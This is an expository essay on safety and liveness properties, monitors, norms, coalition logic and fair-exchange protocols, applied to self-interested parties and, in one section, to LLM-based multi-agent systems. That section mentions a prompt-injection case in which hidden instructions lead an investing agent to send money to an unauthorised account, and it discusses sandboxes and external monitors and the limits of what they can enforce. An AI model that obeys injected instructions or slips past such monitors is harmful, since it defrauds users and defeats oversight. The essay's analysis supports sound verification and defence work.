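# Safety and liveness properties for autonomous agents that act in parties' own interests

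## Safety and liveness as properties of runs

Safety and liveness are the two basic kinds of guarantee in the theory of concurrent systems, which are made of several components that run at the same time and affect one another. A safety guarantee means that something never happens, such as two trains occupying the same stretch of track. A liveness guarantee means that something eventually happens, such as a waiting print job being printed. Computer scientists worked out the two notions in the 1970s and 1980s for programs that share a machine, but they apply just as well to dealings between people and firms.

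A buyer and a seller trade through software agents. Each is a party, meaning a person or organisation with interests of its own, and an agent is whatever acts for a party, here a piece of software. The buyer's agent places an order, pays, and hands over a delivery address. The seller's agent takes the money and arranges the dispatch. The buyer requires that the seller never pass the address to a third party, which is a safety requirement, and that goods the buyer has paid for eventually arrive, which is a liveness requirement. The classical theory shows how to prove that a system meets such requirements, assuming that its components follow their programs, but a seller with something to gain may violate that assumption.

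The distinction goes back to Lamport (1977), who wrote informally in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that a safety property states that something will not happen and a liveness property states that something must happen. Robert Floyd had earlier proved partial correctness (if the program stops, its answer is right) and termination (it does stop) for programs with a single process. Lamport generalised these properties because, as he recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), few algorithms with several processes were supposed to stop. His example was a producer that puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer that takes them out. The safety requirement is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. Two processes that do nothing meet this requirement, so safety alone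 is rarely enough.

### Runs, properties and temporal operators

A run is one complete history of a system, written as an infinite sequence of states s₀ s₁ s₂ …, in which a single step leads from each state to the next. If the system stops, its last state repeats forever. In the trade, a state records who has paid, where the parcel is and what messages the agents have just sent. A property is the set of runs that meet some requirement. A system has the property when every run it can produce is in that set.

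Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, brought to programming a branch of logic that philosophers had developed for reasoning about time. It allows short formulas in place of long descriptions of sets of runs. The four operators needed here are in the notation of Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*:

- G p: p is true now and always from now on.
- F p: p is true now or eventually becomes true.
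- A p: p holds on all runs that start from the present state.
- E p: p holds on at least one run that starts from the present state.

Let *disclosed* be true in a state where the seller has just passed the address to a third party, *paid* where the buyer has just paid, and *delivered* where the goods have just arrived. The buyer's demands become

A G ¬*disclosed*

A G (*paid* → F *delivered*)

These formulas require that, on all runs, the seller never discloses the address and delivery eventually follows whenever the buyer pays. Without the outer G, the delivery formula would cover only a payment made in the first state. A buyer with many open orders would write a separate delivery formula for each order number, since otherwise a single parcel could satisfy the requirement for two payments.

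The operators A and E are duals, so denying A G ¬*disclosed* means asserting E F *disclosed*, that the address eventually gets out on some run. Emerson and Halpern observe that someone who verifies an existing program usually cares about all runs and so has little need for E. It becomes necessary when a specification has to keep an option open. For example, if the buyer wants to be able to cancel at any time before dispatch, the specification is A G (¬*dispatched* → E F *cancelled*). No single run settles whether a system meets this, because a run on which the buyer never cancels looks the same whether or not cancellation was possible. The requirement is about the system's whole tree of possible futures, so it is not a property in the sense of a set of runs.

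### The formal definitions

Lamport made safety rigorous in 1984. A year later Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave a slightly different definition of it and the first general definition of liveness. Write σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ, and σᵢβ for the run that begins with σᵢ and goes on with β. Then P is a safety property if and only if

for every run σ outside P, there is an i such that for every β, σᵢβ is also outside P.

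Every violation of a safety property has an identifiable point after which nothing can repair it. The address requirement is a safety property. A run that violates it contains a state in which the seller passes the address on, and however the run continues from there, it still contains the disclosure, even if the seller apologizes or pays damages and the third party promises to delete the file.

P is a liveness property if and only if

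for every finite sequence of states α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

With a liveness property, any finite beginning α of a run can be extended so that the whole run satisfies the property. Even if in α the buyer paid three years ago and the seller has ignored a dozen reminders, the run satisfies the delivery requirement if the goods arrive in the next state and the buyer orders nothing more.

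The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one that is physically impossible or that the seller's system could never produce. If the goods were the only copy of a rare book and the seller has burned it, the buyer knows from physical facts that the book will never arrive. The delivery requirement is still a liveness property, because the definition allows continuations in which the book arrives anyway.

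The "good thing" in a liveness property also need not be a single event, unlike the "bad thing" in a safety property. For example, the requirement that a subscription keep delivering boxes of vegetables forever is a liveness property that no single delivery fulfils.

Alpern and Schneider defended their definition of liveness against both looser and stricter alternatives. A looser definition would have to admit a property for which some finite beginning has no acceptable continuation. Such a beginning is a bad thing that the property forbids, so the property would be partly a safety property. They also considered a stricter definition, "absolute liveness", which requires that any acceptable run remain acceptable when it follows any beginning. The requirement that goods be delivered after payment fails this test. A run in which nobody ever pays meets the delivery requirement, but if the same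 run follows a beginning in which the buyer has just paid, the goods never arrive. Absolute liveness is therefore too strict, because a promise to deliver is a clear case of liveness. They did not claim to have proved their own definition correct, and thought it naive to hope for a proof, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well-defined concepts.

### Every property is a safety property and a liveness property combined

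Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Suppose the parties agree that the buyer's money stays in escrow until the goods arrive, and that the goods do arrive. Releasing the money early breaks the agreement irreparably, so the agreement is not a liveness property. A run on which the money stays in escrow forever also breaks it, but the breach never becomes certain at any point on that run, so the agreement is not a safety property either. It combines a safety property, that the money is not released before delivery, with a liveness property, that the goods are eventually delivered. Alpern and Schneider showed that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses closed and dense sets from topology, but the result can also be proved in elementary terms.

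For any property P, let C be the set of runs in which every finite beginning has some continuation in P. Let L be the set of runs that are in P or outside C.

1. C is a safety property. If a run is outside C, some finite beginning of it has no continuation in P. Every other run with that beginning is then outside C too.
2. L is a liveness property. Take any finite sequence α. If α has a continuation in P, the resulting run is in L. If it has none, every run that begins with α is outside C, and so is in L.
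3. P is the intersection of C and L. Every run in P is in C, since each of its beginnings continues into the run itself, and it is in L by definition. Conversely, a run in L that is not outside C must be in P.

The same construction applies to the buyer's two demands taken together. Any beginning without a disclosure can continue into a run that meets both demands, so C consists of the runs on which the seller never discloses the address. L consists of the runs on which either the seller discloses the address or every payment leads to delivery. L is weaker than the plain delivery requirement, but either one gives the same result when combined with C, so the split is not unique.

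The theorem alone is also weaker evidence for the importance of the distinction than it may appear, because the same paper contains a proof that every property of a system with at least two states is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. The case for safety and liveness as the right pair is that they require different proofs. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds in the initial state and that every possible step preserves. To show that the address stays private, for example, one checks that no step of the seller's program sends it out. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. For example, an order might have the number 3 when the buyer has paid, 2 when the goods are packed, 1 when the carrier has them and 0 on arrival. If each step lowers the number, the goods eventually arrive.

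The liveness proof also requires that processes get a turn to take their steps. Pnueli assumed fair scheduling, under which no process that is ready to run waits indefinitely. Lamport had noted that a liveness proof must exclude runs in which one process takes every step, although such runs do not endanger safety.

### Deadlines, and what an observer can know

A promise of eventual delivery is not broken even after three years without a parcel, because the parcel could still arrive. This is absurd for a buyer, so commercial contracts name a date, which turns the requirement from a liveness property into a safety property. If a contract requires delivery within 30 days of payment and the goods have not arrived by then, nothing that happens later can undo the breach. If the seller promises only to deliver within some unspecified limit, the requirement is a liveness property again.

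The deadline is stricter than the original demand, since a parcel that arrives on day 31 satisfies "eventually" but breaks the contract. Each state in a run includes a clock reading, so a run whose clock stays at day 12 forever never passes the deadline, even though nothing arrives. The safety property therefore guarantees delivery only if we also assume that the clock keeps advancing, which is a liveness property. That assumption is reasonable because time does pass in the real world. Pnueli left deadlines aside as a separate, quantitative matter.

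The following table sets out what an observer with a complete record of a run up to the present can establish.

| Requirement | Kind | Can a finite record prove a breach? | Can a finite record prove fulfilment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller never passes on the address | Safety | Yes, at the disclosure | No |
| The goods in one particular order eventually arrive | Liveness | No | Yes, on arrival |
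| Every payment leads to delivery, with no end to the orders | Liveness | No | No |
| The goods in one particular order arrive within 30 days | Safety | Yes, once day 30 has passed | Yes, on timely arrival |

The column on breaches matters most to anyone who wants to hold a seller to a promise. To complain, they need a point at which they can say the promise is broken, and only a requirement with a safety part provides one. The table assumes a complete record, but a buyer who cannot see the seller's outgoing messages may never learn of a disclosure, even if the breach is certain to someone who can.

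### What a monitor can enforce

An observer who can intervene might prevent violations instead of only reporting them. One common mechanism is a monitor that follows the steps of a running system and halts it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and the access controls of operating systems work this way. Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

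The monitor observes only the run in progress, so any policy it enforces must accept or reject each run on its own. This excludes some natural demands. Suppose the buyer wants the seller to keep the address private and also wants third parties to learn *nothing* about where the buyer lives. Whether a message to an advertiser reveals something depends on what the seller's agent would have sent had the buyer lived elsewhere, and the run in progress doesn't show that. The monitor also cannot use information about future steps. If the run so far is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor cannot let it continue on the chance that a later step will remedy it, since the system might stop right there. Any rejection must also come after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions define a safety property.

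Schneider gives an example close to the trade between buyer and seller. Once a customer has paid, his monitor forbids the service provider to do anything except provide the service. The provider can still comply by doing nothing further. A guarantee of service after payment is not a safety property, so no monitor of this kind can enforce it. More generally, halting a system never violates a safety property that a monitor can enforce. Stopping the seller's agent before it starts would protect the buyer's address completely, but the buyer would never receive the goods.

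A deadline makes a breach provable but not preventable, because the converse of Schneider's result is false and a halting monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. His example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. A monitor cannot enforce this rule, because time keeps passing after it halts the program. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps. The 30-day delivery term limits elapsed time, so halting the seller's agent on day 29 does not get the parcel delivered.

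According to Schneider, even the address requirement is enforceable only if the monitor receives every relevant step and the system cannot tamper with the monitor. A rule against sending messages covers only the ways of sending them that it lists, and some ways may lie deep inside the system. If an employee of the seller reads the address aloud over the telephone, no step reaches the monitor.

A later paper, *More Enforceable Security Policies*, defines monitors that can do more than halt a program. They can also suppress an action while letting the program continue, or insert actions of their own. Such a monitor on the seller's agent could block only the message that contains the address and let the rest of the sale proceed. It could also trigger a refund on day 30 if it controls the payment account. It could not deliver the parcel, because the parcel is still in the seller's warehouse.

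## Autonomy and why the guarantees lapse

A monitor on the seller's agent protects the buyer only if the seller installs it and does not tamper with it, and a proof about the seller's program helps the buyer only as long as the seller runs that program. The seller decides whether to meet these conditions, and could earn money by selling addresses.

### What autonomy is

Autonomy here means a party's freedom to choose any action within its power, including one that breaks a norm. A norm is a legitimate expectation that one party has of another under certain conditions, and that the other can violate. For example, a buyer who has paid can expect the seller to ship the goods. The seller is autonomous with respect to this norm because it can keep the goods instead. But if a bank holds the money in escrow, spending it early is not within the seller's power, so the seller's autonomy does not cover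 it.

Engineers often mean something else by "autonomy". Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, call a system autonomous if it decides for itself what to do and when to do it, as an unmanned aircraft might. Singh, in *Autonomous Agents and Ethical Multiagent Systems*, criticises treating autonomy as automation. For Singh, autonomy is social and the counterpart of accountability, and a software agent reflects the autonomy of the party it acts for. Autonomy in this sense has little to do with whether a human is in control. A firm's hundred driverless forklifts are highly automated, but they have no interests that conflict with the firm's. A shopkeeper who takes orders with pen and paper uses no automation but is fully autonomous towards the customers.

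Autonomy also differs from malfunction in how one can model the cause, although a run may look the same in both cases. If a fault in the seller's server exposes the address file, the safety property fails just as it does when the seller sells the file. An engineer can estimate how often disks fail, and that rate does not rise when the data becomes valuable, whereas a seller's decision to sell depends on the price and on whether anyone is likely to notice.

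Autonomy also differs from randomness. Suppose the seller's program picks a carrier at random, with known probabilities. Nobody can predict which carrier will bring a given parcel, but one can still prove something about the average delivery time. But a party that chooses its actions has no fixed probability of breaking a norm.

### The argument for impossibility

In their paper on *KONT*, a framework for comparing sets of norms, Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2017) write that among autonomous parties "we can never ensure traditional liveness or safety". In their hospital examples, a physician has committed to operating in emergencies, and the hospital prohibits the physician from disclosing patients' health information. The physician can still walk out during an emergency, which defeats a liveness requirement, or tell a journalist about a patient, which defeats a safety requirement. The hospital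 can also violate a norm by blocking the physician's access to a patient's record after the patient consents, because it has authorised that access.

Kafalı and colleagues state the claim in one sentence, without a proof, before they move on to definitions that allow a failure if someone is held to account for it. The argument behind the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof that a system has a property covers only the runs that the model of the system allows.
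2. If the property holds in the model, the model contains no run in which a party violates it. The modeller has assumed that the parties comply.
3. Each party decides what its own agent does, and nobody else can make the agent keep to the model.
4. The real system can therefore produce runs that the model leaves out. The guarantee either carries the condition "if every party complies" or is false.

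The first premise follows from what a proof checks. The proof that the goods arrive, in which an order's number falls to 0, checks every step of the seller's program. If the seller takes the money and closes the shop, the proof is still correct, but it did not check that step because the step is not in the program.

One might object to the third premise because people can verify agents, just as they verify ordinary programs. Fisher and colleagues do this for agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Their tool explores every possible execution of the agent's program and checks that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. If harm still occurs, the fault lies in the agent's beliefs about the world. But whoever runs this check needs the program and must specify whose requirements the agent should serve. The seller could use the method to confirm that its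 agent pursues the seller's goals, which might include selling addresses.

The conclusion is about every run a system can produce, not how likely a violation is. An honest seller may trade for forty years without ever disclosing an address, so the actual run satisfies the safety property. The buyer still has no guarantee, because the seller could have disclosed it at any time.

The word "never" is too strong. The second premise assumes compliance only where some party can violate the property, and there are properties that no party can violate. Two robots in separate locked rooms cannot collide, however their owners program them. Some protocols also keep their guarantees when a limited number of participants deviate. The argument therefore supports only the narrower claim that a traditional guarantee fails wherever the parties who want to break it can. Anyone who wants to keep the guarantee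 can state the assumption of compliance explicitly or remove those parties' ability to break the guarantee.

### Proofs with an assumption about the other party

Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, define an open system as one that interacts with an environment that neither the system nor its implementor controls. They acknowledge that no system behaves as intended if its environment is hostile enough. A specification therefore consists of an assumption E about the environment, which for the buyer includes the seller, and a guarantee M about the system.

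Suppose the seller has given the buyer a secret discount. The buyer's agent promises never to reveal the discount (M), on the assumption that the seller never discloses the buyer's address (E). The obvious way to write this is "E implies M". But suppose the buyer's agent reveals the discount on Monday and the seller discloses the address on Friday. E is false of this run, so "E implies M" is true of it, and the buyer's agent has met its specification even though it broke its promise first. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications*, fix this by requiring that M remain true at least one step longer than E. For a pair of safety properties like these, this means:

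for every n, if the first n states of the run do not violate E, the first n + 1 states do not violate M.

On Monday the seller had not yet disclosed anything, so the buyer's leak now violates the specification.

The stronger form also makes it possible to combine two promises that depend on each other. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) describe two systems that each guarantee never to send a certain value, provided the other never sends it a certain value. The trade has the same structure if the seller's agent promises to protect the address as long as the buyer's agent protects the discount. With plain implications, a run in which both agents leak satisfies both specifications, because both assumptions are false. Under the stronger form, each agent must keep its secret at least until the state after the other leaks, so neither can leak first and they cannot leak at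 the same time. If both agents meet their specifications, neither secret ever gets out.

This reasoning fails for liveness. Suppose the buyer promises to pay eventually if the goods eventually arrive, and the seller promises to ship eventually if the money eventually comes. If both wait forever, both have kept their promises. The argument about the discount and the address relied on a first state in which someone leaks, but a promise to do something eventually has no first moment at which it is broken. Abadi and Lamport therefore warn that whether such a combination is valid depends on the kind of properties.

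All this is sound as long as the assumptions hold. If the seller discloses the address in the hundredth state, the buyer's agent must protect the discount up to and including that state. After that, its specification allows it to do anything, including publishing the seller's prices. The theorem that both secrets are safe if both agents comply remains true, but it no longer protects anyone, and it does not determine what the seller now owes the buyer. With a complete record of the run, the buyer can still establish who broke their promise first, because an agent that meets the stronger specification never breaks its guarantee before the other side has broken the assumption.

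The buyer could also drop the assumption altogether. Fisher and colleagues check their agents in an unrestricted environment, where anything may happen outside the agent. Properties proved this way hold whatever other parties do, but they concern only the agent's own decisions. The buyer can prove that the agent never authorises payment of the same invoice twice, but not that the address stays private or that the goods arrive, because those depend on what the seller does.

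### Making violations impossible

The alternative is regimentation, which uses technical means to make violating a norm impossible. *Desen* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2019) takes the term from Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot. The contrasting term is regulation, in which parties can violate a norm but are held accountable if they do. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, presents a similar choice between regimentation and enforcement when discussing how a designer can get agents to comply with norms.

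The impossibility argument does not apply where regimentation works, because the system cannot produce the runs that the model leaves out. In the hospital example in *Desen*, software opens a patient's electronic record to a physician only if the patient has consented or the authorities have declared a national emergency in the area. A physician cannot read a celebrity's file out of curiosity, assuming that the software works and that the hospital, which is also a party, leaves it in place.

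Once the patient has consented and the physician has read the record, no technical mechanism can prevent the physician from disclosing its contents, as Kafalı and colleagues point out. The hospital can disable printing and block outgoing email, but the physician can still tell someone the diagnosis. Monitoring more channels would not solve this problem, because the physician must know the diagnosis to treat the patient. The only way to make disclosure impossible is to deny the physician access to the record, which would leave the patient untreated. The hospital therefore uses software to control who opens the record, and a prohibition to govern what the physician does afterwards.

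Regimentation also suits safety properties better than liveness properties. It can remove options, such as opening a file without consent, but it cannot make a surgeon operate, just as a monitor could not deliver the seller's parcel. If a machine performs the required action itself, as with the automatic refund, the guarantee no longer depends on the party's choice.

### Social laws

Much research on multi-agent systems follows a related idea. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a project at Stanford to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Having one person program all the robots would be impractical, but robots that had to negotiate every time they met would get little done. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, restrictions that the designers agree on in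 advance, such as keeping to the right of the path.

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's formal example, robots travel on an n by n grid to destinations that they receive at random times, and two robots collide if they are on the same square. The simplest law sends all robots along one fixed route that snakes through every square and returns to its start, and requires them to keep moving. No collisions can occur, even if the robots have no sensors, and each robot reaches any destination in a number of steps of order n². On a 100 by 100 grid, though, a robot may have to pass through nearly 10,000 squares to reach the one next to it. Shoham and Tennenholtz also designed a more flexible law for robots that can detect others one square away. It uses one-way lanes and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first, which permits far more direct routes.

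These proofs establish both safety (the robots never collide) and liveness (they always arrive). But Shoham and Tennenholtz rule out collisions only "provided that all programmers abide by the law". Under the simplest law, a single robot that stops to save energy breaks the guarantee, because the robot behind it cannot see it and has to keep moving.

Singh objects that social laws of this kind violate the agents' autonomy because they are global constraints that eliminate every violating action. This is true of the mathematical model, which omits the forbidden moves. In the building, however, a programmer can still write a robot that drives on the left, so the law has not removed anyone's autonomy; the theory just doesn't account for it. If the department laid rails that forced the robots onto the permitted route, the programmers would lose their autonomy over the route, and the guarantee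 against robots taking forbidden routes would be real. Singh's objection would then be about what the guarantee rules out, since in Singh's view some deviations are desirable, and regimentation prevents those as well.

Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, concedes that the earlier theory assumes obedience, and that obedience may be irrational when different designers build the agents. He therefore looks for laws that agents have no reason to break. In his main model two cautious agents judge each strategy by its worst possible outcome. A law leaves each agent a set of permitted strategies, and it can be stable only if no forbidden strategy has a better worst case than the best permitted one, as long as the other agent obeys. In symbols, if the law restricts the first agent to the strategies S′ and the second to T′, and U is the first agent's payoff, then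 there must be no forbidden strategy s* for which

min over t in T′ of U(s*, t) > max over s in S′ of [ min over t in T′ of U(s, t) ].

The same must hold with the two agents' roles reversed. The rule to keep right passes this test because a robot that drives on the left among robots that obey the rule risks a head-on collision. A bare rule against selling addresses fails it if selling the address doesn't change the seller's income from the trade, because the seller then earns more by selling it, whatever the obedient buyer does. Tennenholtz also shows that some encounters have no stable law, and that finding a stable law is computationally intractable in general.

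Stability is a weaker guarantee than regimentation because the agent can still deviate. The designer predicts that it will not, based on what it wants and how cautious it is. This prediction covers the case where one agent deviates while the other obeys. If the designer is wrong about the payoffs or about how the agent weighs risks, the agent may break the law.

### A specification for AI agents

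The assumption of compliance reappears in current work on AI agents. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes systems in which several agents based on large language models work on a task together. The agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and delegate work to one another through the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A). Researchers had analysed the two protocols separately, so Allegrini and colleagues built a common framework of two models.

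The host agent model describes the agent that deals with the user. Its core, which contains a language model, works out what the user wants. A registry lists the available external agents and tools. An orchestrator divides the task into sub-tasks and records which must wait for others, and a communication layer sends the sub-tasks out. In one example, a user asks for a budget and an investment of $1,000. The host assigns one external agent to collect market data, a second to calculate the risk, and a third to make the investment.

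The task lifecycle model follows a single sub-task from its creation. The sub-task may have to wait for other sub-tasks. Once it is ready, the host dispatches it or carries it out itself, and the sub-task completes or fails. After a failure, the host can retry or choose a fallback agent. The sub-task's final state is completed, cancelled or error.

For these models Allegrini and colleagues formulate 30 properties in temporal logic.

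| Kind of property | Host agent | Task lifecycle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 6 | 6 | Every request from the user eventually gets a response |
| Safety | 5 | 5 | The host calls on an external agent only if that agent has passed validation |
| Fairness | 2 | 0 | Every call to another agent eventually gets a response |
| Reachability | 2 | 0 | The host can reach a state in which it replies to the user |
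| Completeness | 1 | 0 | Every request leads to a plan or to a clarification of what the user wants |
| Transition constraints | 0 | 3 | A failed sub-task without a fallback goes to retry, error or cancellation |

All ten safety properties restrict the order of the host's own steps and records. The host can therefore satisfy them however other parties behave, but for the same reason they guarantee little about those parties. The validation property, for example, requires a check before the host calls on an external agent, and Allegrini and colleagues assume that the module carrying out the check works correctly. The property still holds if an agent behaves well during the check and badly afterwards. Allegrini and colleagues also mention that a malicious agent might hide instructions in text that the investing agent reads (a prompt injection attack) to make it transfer money to an unauthorised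 account. None of the 30 formulas rules this out once both agents have passed validation.

Three properties directly require other parties to act: every sub-task the host sends out eventually produces a result, every call to another agent gets a response, and so does every call to a tool server. The last two are the fairness properties, although they have the same form as the buyer's demand for delivery, A G (*call* → A F *response*). Allegrini and colleagues call fairness an assumption that keeps the host from waiting forever, but elsewhere they treat these properties as a defence that verifies that communication is available under adversarial conditions. A hostile agent can make the formula false by not answering.

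Other properties depend on compliance indirectly. Suppose the agent that collects market data accepts its sub-task and never delivers. One safety property forbids the host to start a sub-task before those it depends on are complete, so the host cannot ask for the risk calculation. Another forbids the host to respond to the user before it has started every sub-task in the plan. But the first liveness property requires that the user eventually get a response. Unless a fallback agent supplies the data or the host draws up a new plan, the host cannot satisfy all three properties. Allegrini and colleagues allow for a time limit on the data agent, which ends the waiting but leaves the data sub-task incomplete.

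The reachability properties are less vulnerable. The formula for the host's reply, E F *reply*, holds if everyone cooperates on at least one possible run, so other parties' freedom to refuse does not by itself make it false. But the formula does not assure the user that a reply will come.

### Agents whose plans nobody knows in advance

In these formulas the host's own language model is a reliable component that eventually produces a plan. Foster (2026) observes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that such a model generates its course of action while it runs, from goals, observations and memory. Anyone verifying the agent beforehand can examine only the generator, because the plan does not exist yet. Foster therefore proposes to judge agents by "behavioural correctness", that is, by criteria for behaviour over time relative to goals and constraints.

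Safety and liveness are among these criteria. An agent should never hold two conflicting commitments at once, for example, and should eventually respond to every high-priority request. Foster also defines a safety envelope, a set of states that the agent must never leave. Let Π be the generator and π a policy, which assigns an action to each history of observations and actions. The agent satisfies the envelope if

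for every policy π that Π may generate, every state reachable under π is in the envelope.

The definition covers every plan the agent might generate, so Foster expects that a direct proof may be intractable or succeed only vacuously. The proposed solution is to enforce the important limits outside the generator, in a smaller mechanism that people can verify, such as a sandbox or a budget controller. The designer then does not have to prove that the agent will never try to overspend, because the payment system will block it.

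This is regimentation, and it would secure some of Allegrini and colleagues' properties better than others. Ordinary code in the communication layer can hold back the risk calculation until the market data arrives, but no outside check can ensure that the language model eventually produces a plan for the user's investment. Foster also proposes criteria that tolerate failure. An agent may count as correct if its results are good enough given its resources, or if they stay within a known distance of the best possible ones.

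Foster also addresses a different difficulty from the one Kafalı and colleagues address. An agent that serves only its owner's interests may still be unpredictable to the owner, and a seller's program may cheat the buyer while being predictable to the seller. An outside mechanism helps with an unpredictable agent if the person who wants the guarantee controls the machine the agent runs on. The buyer can put a spending limit on their own agent, but has no such control over the seller's.

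Foster does recognise this problem where one agent delegates work to another. What an agent can do differs from what it has authority to do, and a delegate may have goals that conflict with the delegator's. Foster asks who is responsible when such a delegate misbehaves, and considers it an open problem how authority, constraints and accountability should carry over from one agent to the next.

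## What can still be guaranteed against self-interested parties

The buyer cannot stop the seller from selling an address it already has, but some requirements don't depend on the seller. For instance, a buyer can avoid losing money by never paying. We can find the limits of such guarantees by asking, for each requirement, which parties could secure it on their own, whatever the others do.

### What a coalition can enforce

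Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-time temporal logic*, developed a logic for this question, known as ATL. It replaces the operators A and E, which range over all runs or some run, with an operator that names a group C of parties, called a coalition:

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ: the parties in C have strategies that make φ true, whatever the other parties do.

A strategy specifies a party's next action after every possible history. If C is empty, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ means the same as A φ, because C has no members to restrict the run. If C contains every party, it means the same as E φ, because the parties can together choose any run.

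Consider the trade before the buyer has paid or given the seller an address:

- ⟨⟨*buyer*⟩⟩ G ¬*disclosed* is true, because the buyer can keep the address secret.
- ⟨⟨*buyer*⟩⟩ F *delivered* is false, because the seller can refuse to ship.
- ⟨⟨*buyer*, *seller*⟩⟩ (G ¬*disclosed* ∧ F *delivered*) is true, because the two can trade honestly.

Once the seller has the address, ⟨⟨*buyer*⟩⟩ G ¬*disclosed* becomes false. The formula ⟨⟨*seller*⟩⟩ G ¬*disclosed* is still true, but it means only that the seller can keep the address private.

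The formula for honest trade puts two temporal requirements under one strategy operator, so it needs ATL\*, an extension of the logic ATL. Alur and colleagues found that checking an ATL formula takes time linear in the size of the model and the length of the formula, whereas checking an ATL\* formula takes doubly exponential time.

The buyer can guarantee privacy, but only by never receiving anything by post. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) addresses this weakness by considering whether a coalition has a single strategy that secures both a temporal property and a minimum long-run average of some quantity, such as parcels per month. Another extension adds deadlines. In the notation of *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (2025), the formula ⟨⟨*seller*⟩⟩ (¬*disclosed* U≤30 *delivered*) means that the seller can deliver within 30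 days without disclosing the address before delivery.

Like any proof about a model, these results can fail if a party can make a move that the model omits. For example, if the seller can buy the buyer's address from a data broker, the buyer cannot keep it private by withholding it.

### Fair exchange

Suppose a buyer wants an e-book and the seller wants a digital payment, but neither will go first. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner require three things of a protocol for this exchange. If both parties follow it and the items are as described, both get what they wanted. A party that follows it eventually finishes, with either a success or an abort. If one party cheats, the honest party loses nothing of value. In its strong form, this last requirement, fairness, is a safety property because the protocol must never end with one party holding the other's item while the other has nothing.

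Two parties who distrust each other cannot achieve this on their own. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi argued this in 1980 for the signing of contracts, and Michael Rabin did so independently for the exchange of secrets. The idea of the proof is short:

1. Suppose a fair protocol exists. At the start neither party can obtain the other's item, and at the end of an honest run both can.
2. Each message gives new information only to the party that receives it. There must therefore be a message after which exactly one party, say the buyer, can obtain the other's item.
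3. The buyer stops there and keeps the e-book. The seller has followed the protocol and never gets the payment, so the protocol was not fair.

Torabi Dashti and Mauw, in a survey also titled *Fair Exchange*, point out that fast and reliable channels do not help against a party that withholds its message. If there is no limit on how long messages may take, the exchange can fail even when both parties are honest, because if one party's computer crashes, the other cannot tell the crash from a slow connection.

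A third party whom both trust solves the problem. In the simplest version, both send their items to a mediator, who checks them and passes them on. This is costly if the mediator has to handle every sale. Micali, in *Fair Electronic Exchange with Invisible Trusted Parties*, describes a protocol in which the mediator acts only when something goes wrong. He presents it for certified email and suggests using it for digital goods as well, where it gives the seller proof of delivery:

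1. The seller encrypts the e-book together with both parties' names, so that only the mediator can decrypt it, and sends the encrypted file to the buyer.
2. The buyer signs the encrypted file and returns the signature as a receipt.
3. The seller sends the e-book unencrypted.
4. If the e-book does not arrive, the buyer sends the encrypted file and the signature to the mediator. The mediator decrypts the file, sends the e-book to the buyer and sends the receipt to the seller.

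The mediator has to send the receipt because a dishonest buyer might skip step 2 and go straight to the mediator for the e-book. The seller could encrypt garbage in step 1, but would then hold a receipt only for garbage.

*Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, by Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, proves a limit on fair and timely contract-signing protocols that keep a mediator in the background. In any such protocol, a party that puts off calling the mediator gives the other an advantage, because the other can for a while decide alone whether the contract takes effect. A house buyer with this advantage could use the time to look for a cheaper house.

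The mediator also has to be honest and available. In ATL terms, the buyer cannot enforce fairness alone but can in coalition with the mediator.

### A swap that leaves no honest party worse off

The protocol in Herlihy's *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (2018) achieves something close to fair exchange without a human mediator. It uses blockchains, which are public ledgers where anyone can publish a record that nobody can later alter. A smart contract is a small program on a blockchain that holds an asset and transfers it when certain conditions are met.

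In Herlihy's example, Carol wants to sell her Cadillac for bitcoins. Alice wants the car but has only alt-coins, another cryptocurrency. Bob is willing to trade bitcoins for alt-coins. Alice should therefore pay Bob, Bob should pay Carol, and Carol should transfer the car's title to Alice, but none of them trusts the others.

Each party puts its asset into a contract with two locks. The hashlock contains a number h = H(s), where H is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Whoever is due to receive the asset can claim it by supplying the secret s. The timelock returns the asset to its owner if nobody supplies s in time. Let Δ be long enough for one party to publish or change a contract and for another to notice. Counting time from the start, the protocol runs as follows:

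1. Alice invents s and publishes a contract that gives Bob her alt-coins if he supplies s before 6Δ.
2. When Bob sees Alice's contract, he publishes one that gives Carol his bitcoins if she supplies s before 5Δ.
3. When Carol sees Bob's contract, she publishes one that gives Alice the car's title if Alice supplies s before 4Δ.
4. Alice sends s to Carol's contract and gets the title, which reveals s to Carol.
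5. Carol sends s to Bob's contract and gets the bitcoins, which reveals s to Bob.
6. Bob sends s to Alice's contract and gets the alt-coins.

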